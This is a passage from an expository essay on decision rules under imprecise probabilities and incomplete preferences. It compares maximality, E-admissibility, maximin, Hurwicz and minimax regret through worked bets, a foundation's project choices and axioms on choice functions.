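*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock 2020) shows which principles separate the rules. De Bock considers functions that take any finite menu of bets and return the ones the agent doesn't reject. On his interpretation, an agent rejects a bet when it is convinced that some other bet on the menu is better, meaning that it would pay a small positive price to swap. It doesn't need to know which bet is better or what the price is.

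De Bock derives several conditions from this interpretation. Adding the same bet to every option on the menu doesn't change which options the agent rejects. A certain gain is desirable, gaining nothing is not, and sums and positive multiples of desirable bets are desirable. A more technical condition expresses the idea that a desirable bet is still desirable after a small enough charge. He calls choice functions that satisfy all these conditions Archimedean. E-admissibility and maximality are both Archimedean, and each is characterised by these conditions plus one axiom of its own.

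The first axiom, binariness, requires that the agent may choose an option from a menu exactly when it may choose that option from a pair with each of the others. An Archimedean choice function is binary if and only if it is maximality for some set of probabilities.

The second axiom is mixingness. Roughly, if the agent rejects an option from a menu once mixtures of the menu's options are added, it must already reject that option without them. An Archimedean choice function satisfies mixingness if and only if it is E-admissibility for some set of probabilities.

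Bet 5 shows that each rule violates the axiom that the other satisfies. E-admissibility is not binary, because it permits bet 5 on each of the five menus that pair it with one other bet but rejects it on the menu of all six. Maximality is not mixing, because it permits bet 5 on the full menu but would reject it if the agent could also take bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80%. That mixture has an expected payoff of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

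De Bock also proves that a choice function satisfying all three conditions must maximise expected utility for a single probability. An agent with more than one probability in its set must therefore give up binariness or mixingness if it keeps the Archimedean conditions. Binariness seems easier to give up on his interpretation of rejection, which allows an agent to reject an option because it is convinced that something else on the menu is better, without knowing what. With bet 5, for example, the agent can be sure that either bet 2 or bet 3 has a higher expected payoff, but binariness requires it to identify one that does. However, mixingness has less appeal for an agent that cannot randomise, because it treats the fact that a mixture would beat bet 5 as a reason against that bet even when no mixture is available.

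### A rule between the two

*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes a rule with an adjustable parameter ε. An option passes if, for each rival, the agent can choose a probability from its set at which the option does at least as well, with no two of the chosen probabilities more than ε apart. When ε = 0, the probabilities must all be the same, and the rule is E-admissibility. When ε is large enough, the limit on distance has no effect, and the rule is maximality.

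Bet 5 needs p to be at least 0.4125 against bet 2 and at most 0.35 against bet 3, and any value between these works against the other bets. The two values are 0.0625 apart. Jansen and colleagues measure distance by adding the differences in probability across all states, here heads and tails, so the distance is 0.125 and bet 5 passes when ε is at least that large. Bets 4 and 6 don't pass for any ε.

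The motivating example for the rule is a politician who consults a panel of experts. E-admissibility requires that a single expert consider the option best. Maximality requires only that, for each alternative, some expert doesn't think it better than the option, however much these experts disagree with one another. The parameter ε limits how much those experts may disagree.

In an example from Jansen and colleagues, four acts depend on two states, and the probability of the first state is between 0.3 and 0.8. The acts' payoffs in the two states are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 11/35). Only the first two acts are E-admissible. All four are maximal, and maximin permits the third and fourth because both have a lowest expected payoff of 0.4. The fourth passes the new test at ε = 0.2, while the third fails at 0.3 and passes at 0.6. Jansen and colleagues suggest this is a reason to prefer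 the fourth.

ε is more useful as a measurement than as a rule. It measures how much the probabilities must disagree for an option to be permissible, and multiplying all the payoffs by 100 would not change it. But the theory doesn't determine how large ε should be. Levi would object to any value that admits bet 5, and a defender of maximality would object to any value that excludes it, since the agent prefers no other option to bet 5.

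They also propose measuring the size of the set of probabilities at which each E-admissible option is best. In Troffaes's example, bet 3 is best over a stretch of p about 0.27 wide, bet 2 over 0.12, and bet 1 over only 0.03. Choosing bet 3 for its wider stretch means treating the values of p as roughly equally likely, and an agent that knew this much could average over them and wouldn't need a set.

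They also remark that under complete ignorance about the states, every act is E-admissible unless another act dominates it in every state. This is true only if the agent can also choose mixtures. No other act dominates their third act, which pays 0.4 in both states, but at every probability one of the first two acts is worth at least 0.5. If p could be anything from 0 to 1 in the six-bet example, maximality would permit all six bets, but E-admissibility would still reject bets 4 and 5.

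### Testing the rules by computer

Six bets on a coin are easy to check by hand. With many states and options, the standard method is linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the states, and the constraints are what the agent knows about them, for example that the probability of heads is at least 0.28.

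Interval dominance requires the lowest and highest expected payoff of each option, which takes 2n optimization programs for n options. Maximality takes n² − n, one for each ordered pair of options, to find the smallest expected advantage of the first over the second. If that advantage is positive, maximality rules out the second option. It is 0.02 for bet 1 over bet 6 and 0.05 for bet 5 over bet 4, so bets 6 and 4 are eliminated.

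E-admissibility requires comparing an option with all its rivals together, but *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information* (Utkin and Augustin 2005) gives a test that solves only one optimization problem for each option. The test looks for a probability distribution under which the option does at least as well as every rival. It treats the total probability as a variable, capped at 1, and maximizes it. The option is E-admissible if and only if the maximum is 1. Bet 5 fails because p would have to be at least 0.4125 and at most 0.35.

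For the six bets, interval dominance takes 12 programs, maximality 30 and E-admissibility 6. The E-admissibility programs are larger because each has an extra constraint for every option. Jansen and colleagues' rule also takes one program per option, but each program has many more variables because it uses a separate probability distribution for each rival option.

Troffaes suggests applying interval dominance first, even if the agent intends to use a stricter rule, because maximality and E-admissibility would also reject every option that interval dominance rejects. This saves no work with six bets, because it removes only bet 4. With 1,000 options, maximality alone would take 999,000 programs. If interval dominance first cut the list to 100, the two steps together would take 11,900.

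Interval dominance is less useful when the agent must make a sequence of choices. Programmers usually solve such problems by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last choice and discards rejected options at each stage. Troffaes, citing his work with Gert de Cooman, reports that this method does not work with interval dominance. Because dynamic programming is exponentially faster than checking every complete plan, he recommends maximality or E-admissibility for these problems.

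## Three projects and every menu of them: what choices reveal

A foundation can fund one of three projects. It cares about health and education but has not decided how to weigh them. Project x, a clinic, scores 10 for health and 0 for education. Project y, a school, scores 0 and 10. Project z, which puts nurses into schools, scores 4 and 4. The scores are the same as in the four-option example, with u₁ now measuring health and u₂ education.

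An observer who didn't know these scores could still collect the foundation's choice correspondence. Maximality and E-admissibility produce different ones.

| Menu | Maximality permits | E-admissibility permits |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x, y | x, y |
| x, z | x, z | x, z |
| y, z | y, z | y, z |
| x, y, z | x, y, z | x, y |

E-admissibility permits z when the only alternative is x, because z is better for education, and when the only alternative is y, because z is better for health. It rules z out when all three projects are available, because x is best for health, y is best for education, and z does not come first under any weighted average of the two scores. Maximality permits z on all three menus, since the foundation prefers neither x nor y to z.

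The table lists everything the foundation may choose, which is more than an ordinary choice shows. If the foundation funds the clinic, we learn that its preferences permit the clinic, but not that they rule out the school. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, uses this point against economists who infer that people have complete preferences because they always choose something when they have to. Collecting the full lists is hard even in a laboratory. In one case Bouacida studied, the method recovered the whole choice correspondence for 18% of subjects and put bounds on it for another 40%.

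### Five conditions on choice

Let C(S) be the set of options that an agent may choose from a menu S. Theorists compare choice rules by asking how C(S) changes as the menu grows or shrinks.

- Contraction consistency (Sen's α): if the agent may choose an option from a menu, it may choose that option from any smaller menu that contains it.
- Expansion consistency (γ): if the agent may choose an option from each of two menus, it may choose that option from the two menus combined.
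- Sen's β: if the agent may choose either of two options from a menu, and may choose one of them from a larger menu, it may choose the other from the larger menu too.
- Aizerman's condition: if a menu shrinks only by losing options that the agent rejects, the agent may not choose anything from the smaller menu that it rejects from the larger one.
- Path independence: C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)), so choosing from two parts of a menu and then among the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once.

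Sen illustrates contraction consistency with the example that a Pakistani who is world champion at some game must also be Pakistan's champion. Lombardi (2007) repeats the example in *Essays on Behavioural Economic Theory*.

| Condition | Maximality | E-admissibility | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction consistency | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Expansion consistency | Holds | Fails on x, y, z | Holds |
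| Sen's β | Fails once x⁻ is added | Fails on x, y, z | Holds |
| Aizerman's condition | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Path independence | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Project z causes both of E-admissibility's failures. The foundation may choose z from the menu of x and z and from the menu of y and z, but not from the menu of all three, so expansion consistency fails. It may choose either project from the menu of x and z, but from the full menu it may choose x and may not choose z, so β fails.

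Maximality satisfies every condition on the three projects, because it permits everything. It violates β once we add x⁻, the soured clinic with scores (9, −1). From y and x⁻, maximality permits both. If x is also available, it still permits y but rejects x⁻, because the foundation prefers x to x⁻. This seems to count against β more than against maximality. If two options are both permitted from one menu, β requires every larger menu to permit both or neither, which makes sense for exact ties but not for gaps.

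Maximin and the Hurwicz rule satisfy all five conditions because each chooses the top of one fixed ranking. Minimax regret violates even contraction consistency because its ranking changes with the menu. Interval dominance follows the same pattern as maximality because it also permits the undominated options of a transitive relation. Under this relation, one option dominates another when its lowest score is above the other's highest.

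Maximality and E-admissibility both satisfy contraction consistency. Removing other options from a menu cannot add one the agent prefers to a given option, and cannot stop that option from coming top under a utility function. Maximality also satisfies expansion consistency, because if the agent prefers nothing on either of two menus to an option, it prefers nothing on the combined menu to that option. The same argument fails for E-admissibility because an option can come top on the two menus under different utility functions.

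For Aizerman's condition, suppose the agent follows maximality and rejects w from the larger menu. Since its preferences are transitive, moving from w to preferred options ends, as before, at an undominated option that it prefers to w. That option is permitted on the larger menu, so it is still on the smaller one, and the agent rejects w there too. Now suppose the agent follows E-admissibility and w comes top on the smaller menu under some function u. The options that come top under u on the larger menu are all permitted, so they are still on the smaller menu. Since w scores at least as high as they do, it also comes top on the larger menu.

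### Choosing in two stages

Path independence would let the foundation divide its work. One committee could consider x and z while another considers only y. Under E-admissibility, the first committee forwards both its projects and the second forwards y. The foundation then chooses between x and y, as it would have without committees. But this works only if each committee forwards every project that it may choose. If the first committee forwarded only z, the foundation would choose between y and z and might fund z, which it would have rejected from the full menu.

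Path independence is equivalent to contraction consistency plus Aizerman's condition. Suppose the agent may choose an option from two menus combined. By contraction consistency, it may also choose that option from whichever menu contains it, so the option is on the shortlist of options the agent may choose from either menu. The shortlist is part of the combined menu, so by contraction consistency again, the agent may choose the option from the shortlist. *Choice Functions*, a collection of machine-checked proofs, shows that this half of path independence is equivalent to contraction consistency. Aizerman's condition gives the other half, that the agent may choose from the combined menu anything it may choose from the shortlist. The condition applies because the shortlist leaves out only options the agent rejects from the combined menu.

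To derive Aizerman's condition from path independence, suppose S is part of T and contains everything in C(T). Path independence applied to T and itself gives C(C(T)) = C(T). Therefore

C(S) = C(S ∪ C(T)) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)) = C(S ∪ T) = C(T).

Removing rejected options therefore leaves the set of permitted options exactly as it was.

### One relation behind all the choices

An observer with a choice correspondence can ask whether some preference relation would produce it under maximality. Sen proved in 1971 that some acyclic relation, meaning one whose strict preferences never run in a circle, would do so exactly when the correspondence satisfies contraction and expansion consistency.

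We have seen that maximality satisfies both conditions. For the converse, say that the agent prefers v to w if it may choose only v from the menu of v and w. Suppose the agent may choose w from some menu. By contraction consistency, it may also choose w from every pair that w forms with another option on that menu, so it prefers none of those options to w. Now suppose instead that the agent prefers nothing on a menu to w. Then it may choose w from every such pair, and by expansion consistency it may still choose w as we combine the pairs one at a time into the whole menu. The agent's preferences cannot form a circle, because it would then have no option it may choose from the menu of options in the circle.

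De Bock's binariness amounts to these two conditions on finite menus. Project z violates it in the same way that bet 5 did.

An acyclic relation need not be transitive. Ribeiro (2016), in *Preordens Regulares e Indiferença Comportamental*, gives an example with three options, here called a, b and c. The agent chooses only a from a and b, only b from b and c, and either one from a and c. From all three, it chooses only a. These choices satisfy contraction and expansion consistency, but they violate Aizerman's condition because the agent may choose c once b is removed, even though it had rejected b from the full set.

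If we add Aizerman's condition to the other two, the agent's strict preferences must be transitive. Suppose the agent prefers a to b and b to c. By contraction consistency, it may choose neither b nor c from all three, so it may choose only a. By Aizerman's condition, removing b cannot make c permissible. So the agent chooses only a from a and c, which means it prefers a to c. Ribeiro attributes results on transitive strict preferences to Sen in 1971 and Thomas Schwartz in 1976, among others. Moulin (1985) surveys theorems of this kind in *Choice functions over a finite set* and says that none of its main results is original.

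Contraction consistency and β together are stronger still. They hold exactly when the agent chooses the best options according to a complete and transitive relation, as Stewart (2020) explains in *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability*, citing Sen. The idea of the proof is that if the agent may choose either option from a pair, then β makes the two interchangeable on every larger menu that contains both, so we can treat them as tied.

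### Several orderings behind the choices

E-admissibility violates expansion consistency, so in general no single relation explains its choices. But it does satisfy path independence. Mark Aizerman and Andrey Malishevski proved in 1981 that path independence holds exactly when there are several orderings, each ranking all the options without ties, such that the agent may choose an option if and only if it comes top of the menu in at least one of them.

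The easy direction repeats the argument about utility functions. For the other direction, we build the orderings from the choices. We rank first any option that the agent may choose from the set of all options, second any option it may choose from what remains, and so on until none are left. When we placed the highest-ranked option of any menu, the agent could choose it from a set that contained the whole menu. By contraction consistency, the agent may also choose that option from the menu. So no ordering built this way ranks a rejected option highest in a menu.

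We also need enough orderings to account for every permitted choice. Suppose the agent may choose w from a menu S. We build an ordering as before, but take options from outside S for as long as the agent may choose one. When the agent may choose only members of S from the options that remain, S is still intact, so narrowing those options to S removes only rejected ones. Since the agent may choose w from S, Aizerman's condition implies that it may also choose w from the remaining options. We can then place w above the rest of S.

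For the foundation's choices under E-admissibility, this method gives four orderings: x, z, y; y, z, x; x, y, z; and y, x, z. The first two are the foundation's rankings by health and by education, and they alone produce every choice in the table. As Kopylov (2019) notes, Aizerman and Malishevski's construction finds the largest set of orderings that would produce the choices, so the choices need not identify the set the agent uses.

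The other two orderings could also be genuine. If the foundation followed Levi and considered every weighted average of its two scores, it would rank the projects x, y, z when the weight on health was between 0.5 and 0.6, and y, x, z when it was between 0.4 and 0.5. An observer with only these three projects couldn't tell this foundation from one that considers only the health and education scores separately. Adding a better compromise, with scores (6, 6), would distinguish them, because it comes top of a menu with x and y when the two scores have equal weight, but not under either score alone.

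### Eliaz and Ok's axiom

Eliaz and Ok found a single axiom for maximality. They read a permitted option as one that is not inferior to anything available, rather than one at least as good as everything available. Under their weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority, an agent may choose an option w from a menu S containing w if, for every option v it may choose from S, it may choose w from some menu containing v.

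The standard axiom for complete preferences, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires this if there is even one such v. From x, y and x⁻, maximality permits only x and y. The agent may choose x⁻ when y is available, so the standard axiom requires that it be allowed to choose x⁻ here too. Eliaz and Ok's axiom doesn't, because the agent is never allowed to choose x⁻ when x is available. E-admissibility violates even this weaker axiom. From x, y and z, it permits only x and y, but it permits z against each of them separately, so the axiom requires it to permit z as well.

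Lombardi restates the two axioms in terms of which options beat which. Under Eliaz and Ok's axiom, at least one permitted option beats each rejected option. Under the standard axiom, every permitted option beats every rejected option. Lombardi credits this second result to Marco Mariotti. Neither x nor y beats z, so the foundation can't justify rejecting z by pointing to a single project that beats it.

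Ribeiro reports Eliaz and Ok's theorem that any choices satisfying their axiom are the undominated options of some preorder, a reflexive and transitive relation that may have gaps. On finite menus the converse also holds, because every rejected option has an undominated one above it. Ribeiro argues that the axiom is too strong when there are infinite menus and replaces it with two weaker conditions. The first requires the agent to permit w only if, for every option on the menu and not just every permitted one, the agent may choose w from some menu containing that option. It is equivalent to contraction and expansion consistency. The second requires strict choices from pairs to be transitive.

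### What the choices leave open

Under maximality, the choices determine all the agent's strict preferences, since the agent prefers v to w exactly when v is the only one of the two it may choose. But the choices may not distinguish a gap from an indifference, as with pistachio and mint alone. The foundation's choices from x, y and z are the same as those of an agent indifferent between all three.

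Ribeiro calls two options behaviourally indifferent if replacing one with the other on a menu never changes whether the agent may choose the swapped option or which other options the agent may choose. A preorder is regular if, whenever there is a gap between two options, some third option ranks strictly above or below one of them and has a gap with the other. Each preorder has the same strict preferences as exactly one regular preorder, which treats options as indifferent wherever transitivity allows. Ok and Tserenjigmid's convention about indifference has the same effect.

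By the small-improvement test, adding x⁻ to the projects reveals the gaps between x and y and between x and z. It doesn't reveal the gap between y and z, since the foundation doesn't rank either of them above or below any other option. To reveal that gap, we need an option like y⁻, a soured school with scores (−1, 9). The foundation prefers y to y⁻ but has no preference between z and y⁻. Adding a sweetened or soured version of one project doesn't reveal gaps between the others.

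Experimenters disagree about how often gaps show up. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) found that models of incomplete preferences best explained 22% of all subjects. Bouacida found that allowing incomplete preferences explained no more choice correspondences than requiring complete ones. Neither result settles how common gaps are, because when people choose by maximality, an experiment can detect a gap only if it offers an option that exposes it.

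### Bradley's stronger rule

The theorems about Eliaz and Ok's axiom require transitive preferences. Bradley thinks this requirement is too strong for an agent with preference gaps, because transitivity can force a comparison where none is appropriate. In his example, a teacher knows her students' marks only to within a range.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
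| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as different in a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is better at maths and level with him in English. She ranks Bob and Carol the same, because each is better at one subject. She leaves Ann and Carol unranked, because their ranges overlap in both subjects. If her preferences were transitive, she would prefer Ann to Carol.

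Instead of transitivity, Bradley requires what he calls Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Under this condition, no cycle of weak preferences may contain a strict one. The teacher's ranking satisfies it.

Maximality permits Ann and Carol when all three students are available. Bradley objects that the teacher ranks Carol the same as Bob and rejects Bob, so she should reject Carol too. His rule, strong maximality, first rejects every option to which the agent prefers another. It then rejects every option the agent ranks the same as a rejected one, and repeats this step until there is nothing more to reject. Here it permits only Ann. Bradley proves that on finite sets strong maximality always permits at least one option exactly when the preferences are Suzumura consistent. It permits the same options as maximality when preferences are transitive, as they are when they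 come from a utility set.

I don't find the example convincing, because the teacher's tie between Bob and Carol behaves like a gap. Suppose a fourth student, Dan, has Bob's English marks and a maths range of 66–74. The teacher ranks Dan above Bob. But Carol is better than Dan at maths and worse at English, so by the same reasoning the teacher ranks Carol and Dan equally. The teacher then prefers Dan to Bob while treating both as equal to Carol, which violates Suzumura consistency. If only Bob, Carol and Dan were available, strong maximality would reject all three. If the teacher instead treated her lack of preference between Carol and each of the other two as a gap, maximality would permit Carol and Dan.

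Strong maximality satisfies contraction consistency but not always expansion consistency. Carol is permissible against Ann and Bob separately but not against both together, and the same is true of z against x and y. Bradley shows that contraction consistency and two weaker versions of expansion consistency together characterise the rule. Under the first, if the agent may choose each member of a group over a newcomer, or as readily as the newcomer, it may still choose at least one of them after the newcomer joins. The second allows expansion only when the agent may choose an option from both menus, along with everything its choices treat as equivalent to that option.

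### Which rule could produce which choices

Suppose an agent may choose either project from every pair of three projects. The set of projects it may choose from the full menu could then be any of the seven nonempty subsets.

| Permitted from all three | Rule that could produce it |
|---|---|
| All three options | Maximality or E-admissibility |
| Exactly two | E-admissibility but not maximality |
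| Exactly one | Neither |

If the agent rejects any option from the full menu, it violates expansion consistency, which rules out maximality. If it permits only one option, say a, it also violates Aizerman's condition, because removing b makes c permissible, and this rules out E-admissibility too. The teacher's choices under strong maximality also fit neither rule, because removing Bob, whom she rejects, makes Carol permissible.

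Choices that fit neither rule can still have a rationale. Stewart considers an agent with several standards that are acyclic but not transitive. Under the first, a beats c and c beats b, but a and b are unranked. Under the second, a beats b and b beats c, but a and c are unranked. If the agent may choose whatever is undominated under at least one standard, it may choose either option from every pair but only a from all three. Stewart proves that choices can be explained this way exactly when they satisfy contraction consistency and a weak form of expansion consistency. The weak form requires that if an option is the only one the agent may choose from one menu, and the agent may also choose it from another, then the agent may choose that option from the two combined. An agent violates the weak form if it may choose only b from b and c, either option from the other two pairs, and only a from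 all three, so no set of acyclic standards explains its choices.

A failure of expansion consistency rules out maximality, but no choices from finite menus could show that an agent follows maximality rather than E-admissibility. Any choices that maximality produces from transitive preferences satisfy path independence, so some set of orderings would produce them under E-admissibility. For example, the foundation might permit all three projects because it has a third standard that ranks z first.

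An observer could rule out the third standard by offering lotteries, if the foundation evaluates them by expected score under each standard. A fair coin flip between x and y has an expected score of 5 for both health and education, so a foundation with only the two original standards prefers it to z. Under maximality, such a foundation may choose z from the three projects, but not once the coin flip is available. No set of standards could produce this change under E-admissibility, which satisfies De Bock's mixingness.

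## Filling the gaps by maximin, minimax regret or Hurwicz weights

Maximality lets the foundation fund any of its three projects, and E-admissibility rules out one of them. A foundation that needs a full ranking has to fill the gaps in its preferences. Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret do this by turning each project's two scores into a single number.

### One number for each project

Maximin gives each project its lowest score. The clinic x, with scores (10, 0), and the school y, with scores (0, 10), both get 0. The nurses z, with scores (4, 4), get 4, so the foundation funds them.

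The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest scores. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces it to notes that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1951. Let w be the weight on the highest score, which is 1 − α in the notation used so far. Some textbooks instead use α for the weight on the highest score. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010), for example, call it a coefficient of optimism. Projects x and y are each worth 10w, while z is worth 4 whatever the weight. The foundation therefore funds z if w is below 0.4, and x or y if w is above 0.4. All three tie at 0.4.

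Minimax regret first finds the highest score available for health and for education, then measures how far each project falls short.

| Menu | Highest scores (health, education) | Largest regret of x | Largest regret of y | Largest regret of z | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | z |
| x, z | 10, 4 | 4 | – | 6 | x |
| y, z | 4, 10 | – | 4 | 6 | y |
| x, y | 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | – | x, y |

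The foundation switches from x to z when y becomes available, and this is why minimax regret breaches contraction consistency.

With three utility functions, minimax regret can lead to cyclic choices between pairs of options. Suppose options a, b and c score (0, 5, 4), (4, 0, 5) and (5, 4, 0) on the three functions. Given a choice between a and b, the agent takes a, because its largest regret is 4 and b's is 5. The largest regrets are also 4 and 5 in the other two pairs, so the agent takes b over c and c over a.

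Maximin and the Hurwicz rule can't do this, because each gives one fixed ranking, with ties but no gaps. Projects x and y tie, but souring the clinic x to x⁻ lowers its number by one, so the foundation strictly prefers the school y. The original gap would have survived the souring. Every completion removes gaps in this way, which is a drawback if the gaps are there on purpose, as in Thornley's proposal.

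### Changing the scale of one score

The foundation's preferences don't determine the health score's zero point or the size of its units. If we add 5 to every project's health score, or triple every score, u₁ still ranks the projects and all lotteries over them as before. The table gives the choices from x, y and z after each change, with w = 0.2 for the Hurwicz rule.

| Rule | Original scores | Health score plus 5 | Health score times 3 |
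|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | z | y | z |
| Hurwicz | z | y | x |
| Minimax regret | z | z | x |
| Maximality | x, y, z | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| E-admissibility | x, y | x, y | x, y |

Adding 5 to the health scores gives the school (5, 10), so its lowest score is now above the nurses' 4. The addition doesn't affect minimax regret, which uses only differences between health scores, but tripling the health scores triples the health regret of passing up the clinic. Tripling alone happens not to change maximin's choice, because the clinic and the school each have a score of 0, which stays at 0. But if we add 5 to the health scores and then halve them, maximin's choice changes to the school and then back to the nurses.

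Interval dominance also depends on the scale, though less seriously. It permits the soured clinic, (9, −1), alongside the original, (10, 0), because their ranges overlap. Subtracting 9.5 from every health score turns them into (−0.5, −1) and (0.5, 0), and interval dominance then rejects the soured one. But it rejects an option only when that option's highest score is below another's lowest, which makes the option worse under every function. A change of scale can therefore affect how many dominated options the rule rejects, but can't make it reject an undominated one.

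Neither change affects maximality or E-admissibility, even if the foundation considers every weighted average of its scores. Tripling the health scores changes which weights produce each ranking, but the set of rankings stays the same.

Unlike an agent undecided only in its beliefs, the foundation has no common scale for health and education. To choose the nurses by maximin, it must accept that 4 points of education are better than 0 points of health, which is very close to the question it couldn't answer. And if it were willing to treat the points as equivalent, it could add them up, which would put the clinic and the school, with 10 each, above the nurses, with 8.

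One fix could be to make every function run from 0 to 1. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, define a set of utility functions scaled in this way for agents who can rank only some outcomes. But the result depends on which options set the 0 and the 1. If the menu sets them, the clinic and the nurses score (1, 0) and (0, 1) when they are the only two options, and all three rules tie them, although maximin chose the nurses before. If everything the foundation could fund sets them, projects that nobody has proposed affect the choice. Suppose a hospital, too expensive to be on the menu, would score 100 for health. The clinic then scores (0.1, 0), the school (0, 1) and the nurses (0.04, 0.4), and minimax regret chooses the school.

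### Certainty equivalents

*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) proposes a better solution for lotteries over money. The agent has a set of utility functions for money, all of which increase with money but differ in risk aversion. A lottery's certainty equivalent under a function is the sure amount with the same expected utility as the lottery. The agent values each lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent across the set. For example, someone who thinks an even chance of $10,000 or nothing could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 would pay at most $3,500 for it.

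Rescaling a utility function v does not change a lottery's certainty equivalent. The certainty equivalent is the amount c for which v(c) equals the lottery's expected utility, E[v]. Multiplying v by a positive constant or adding a constant changes both sides of v(c) = E[v] in the same way, so the same c still solves the equation.

Suppose an agent has two utility functions, the amount of money m and its square root √m. An even chance of $10,000 or nothing has certainty equivalents of $5,000 and $2,500, so if the agent goes by the lowest certainty equivalent, it prefers a sure $3,000. It makes the same choice if it goes by the lowest expected utility, which is 50 for the lottery and about 54.8 for the sure $3,000. But if we replace √m with 1,000√m, the lowest expected utilities become 5,000 for the lottery and 3,000 for the sure amount, and the agent switches to the lottery. Fabio Maccheroni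 studied a lowest-expected-utility rule in 2002. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that under his rule even a sure amount has several values.

Cautious expected utility also explains a well-known pattern. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. More than half of the 95 subjects in an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made both choices. No single utility function allows this, because the second pair is just the first pair with every chance of winning divided by four. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues produce the pattern with two functions, −exp(−0.0002m) and m to the power 0.8. The first function gives the 80% chance its lowest certainty equivalent, about $2,904, so the agent takes the certain $3,000. In the other pair, the second function gives the lowest values, about $535 for the chance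 of $4,000 and $530 for the chance of $3,000, so the agent takes the chance of $4,000. In *Caution and Reference Effects* (2022), the same economists trace loss aversion, and people's reluctance to part with what they own, to caution about which utility function to use.

The method works because all the functions rank sure amounts of money in the same way, but the foundation's functions rank sure outcomes differently. The foundation could ask how large a grant would be as good for health as the clinic, and how large a grant would be as good for education, but the answers would depend on how much health and education a dollar buys. Using those dollar amounts would still mean choosing a scale.

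### Maximin as caution

The strongest case for maximin concerns agents that are undecided in their beliefs. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that an agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities exactly when its preferences satisfy certain axioms. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and an act that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall. Mixing two acts with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, must not change the preference between them. If two acts are equally good, an even mixture of them must be at least as good as either.

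This theorem starts from complete preferences, so it doesn't explain why someone with gaps should fill them this way. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) starts with the gaps and gives an agent two preference relations. The "objective" relation contains the preferences the agent can convince others are right. It has gaps because it ranks one act at least as high as another only if the act's expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. The "subjective" relation contains the preferences that others cannot convince the agent are wrong. It is complete because the agent eventually has to choose.

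Two conditions connect the objective and subjective relations. Consistency requires the subjective relation to keep every objective weak preference. Default to Certainty requires the subjective relation to strictly prefer a sure outcome to an uncertain act unless the act is objectively at least as good.

Bet 3 from the coin example shows why these conditions lead to maximin. Its expected payoff is between 2.28 and 2.70, depending on the probability of heads. Suppose we offer the agent a choice between bet 3 and a sure amount. If the amount is above 2.28, it is worth more than bet 3 at some probability, so bet 3 is not objectively at least as good. By Default to Certainty, the agent then takes the sure amount. If the amount is 2.28 or less, bet 3 is at least as good at every probability, so by Consistency the agent also ranks it at least as high. The agent therefore treats bet 3 like a sure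 2.28. By the same argument, the agent treats every other bet like a sure amount equal to its lowest expected payoff. Since the subjective relation is transitive, the agent must rank all the bets by those payoffs.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a parallel result for money. Suppose an agent has preference gaps between lotteries, and always fills a gap between a lottery and a sure amount by preferring the sure amount. Then the only way to complete its preferences is to rank each lottery by its lowest certainty equivalent.

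Both results assume caution. If an agent always resolved gaps against the sure outcome, the mirror image of the argument would show that it ranks bets by their highest expected payoffs and so follows maximax. Gilboa and colleagues accept that caution is much more demanding than Consistency, and that critics often find worst-case evaluation unreasonable. Without caution, their theory allows the agent to use the lowest expected payoff over a smaller set of probabilities. For example, an agent that considered only probabilities of heads from 0.4 to 0.6 would value bet 3 at 2.40 and choose it over the sure 2.35 of bet 5. If the subjective relation also satisfies the full independence axiom, the smaller set contains only one probability.

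The results also require the agent to rank every pair of sure outcomes. Jansen and colleagues note that if it can't, it may be unable to compare the worst outcomes of two acts, and maximin may select nothing. The argument from caution is therefore a much better case for maximin when someone is unsure how likely a coin is to land heads than when someone is torn between health and education.

### Which axioms each rule gives up

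Hurwicz supported his rule with axioms. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* notes that he took them from a discussion paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff. In *Games Against Nature*, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) used axioms to study criteria for choosing when nothing is known about the probabilities of the states. We can test the rules against four of his conditions, with utility functions in place of states. The last column is for the rule that gives every function equal weight and ranks options by their average scores.

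| Condition | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option does not change how the old ones rank | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Adding a constant to all scores under one function changes nothing | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Listing the same function twice changes nothing | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| An even mixture of two tied options is at least as good as either | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds |

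Equal weights give the clinic and the school an average of 5 each, but if the foundation lists its health score twice, the clinic's average rises to 6.67 and the school's falls to 3.33. Under the Hurwicz rule, options that score (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are each worth w, but their equal mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 0), is worth only w/2.

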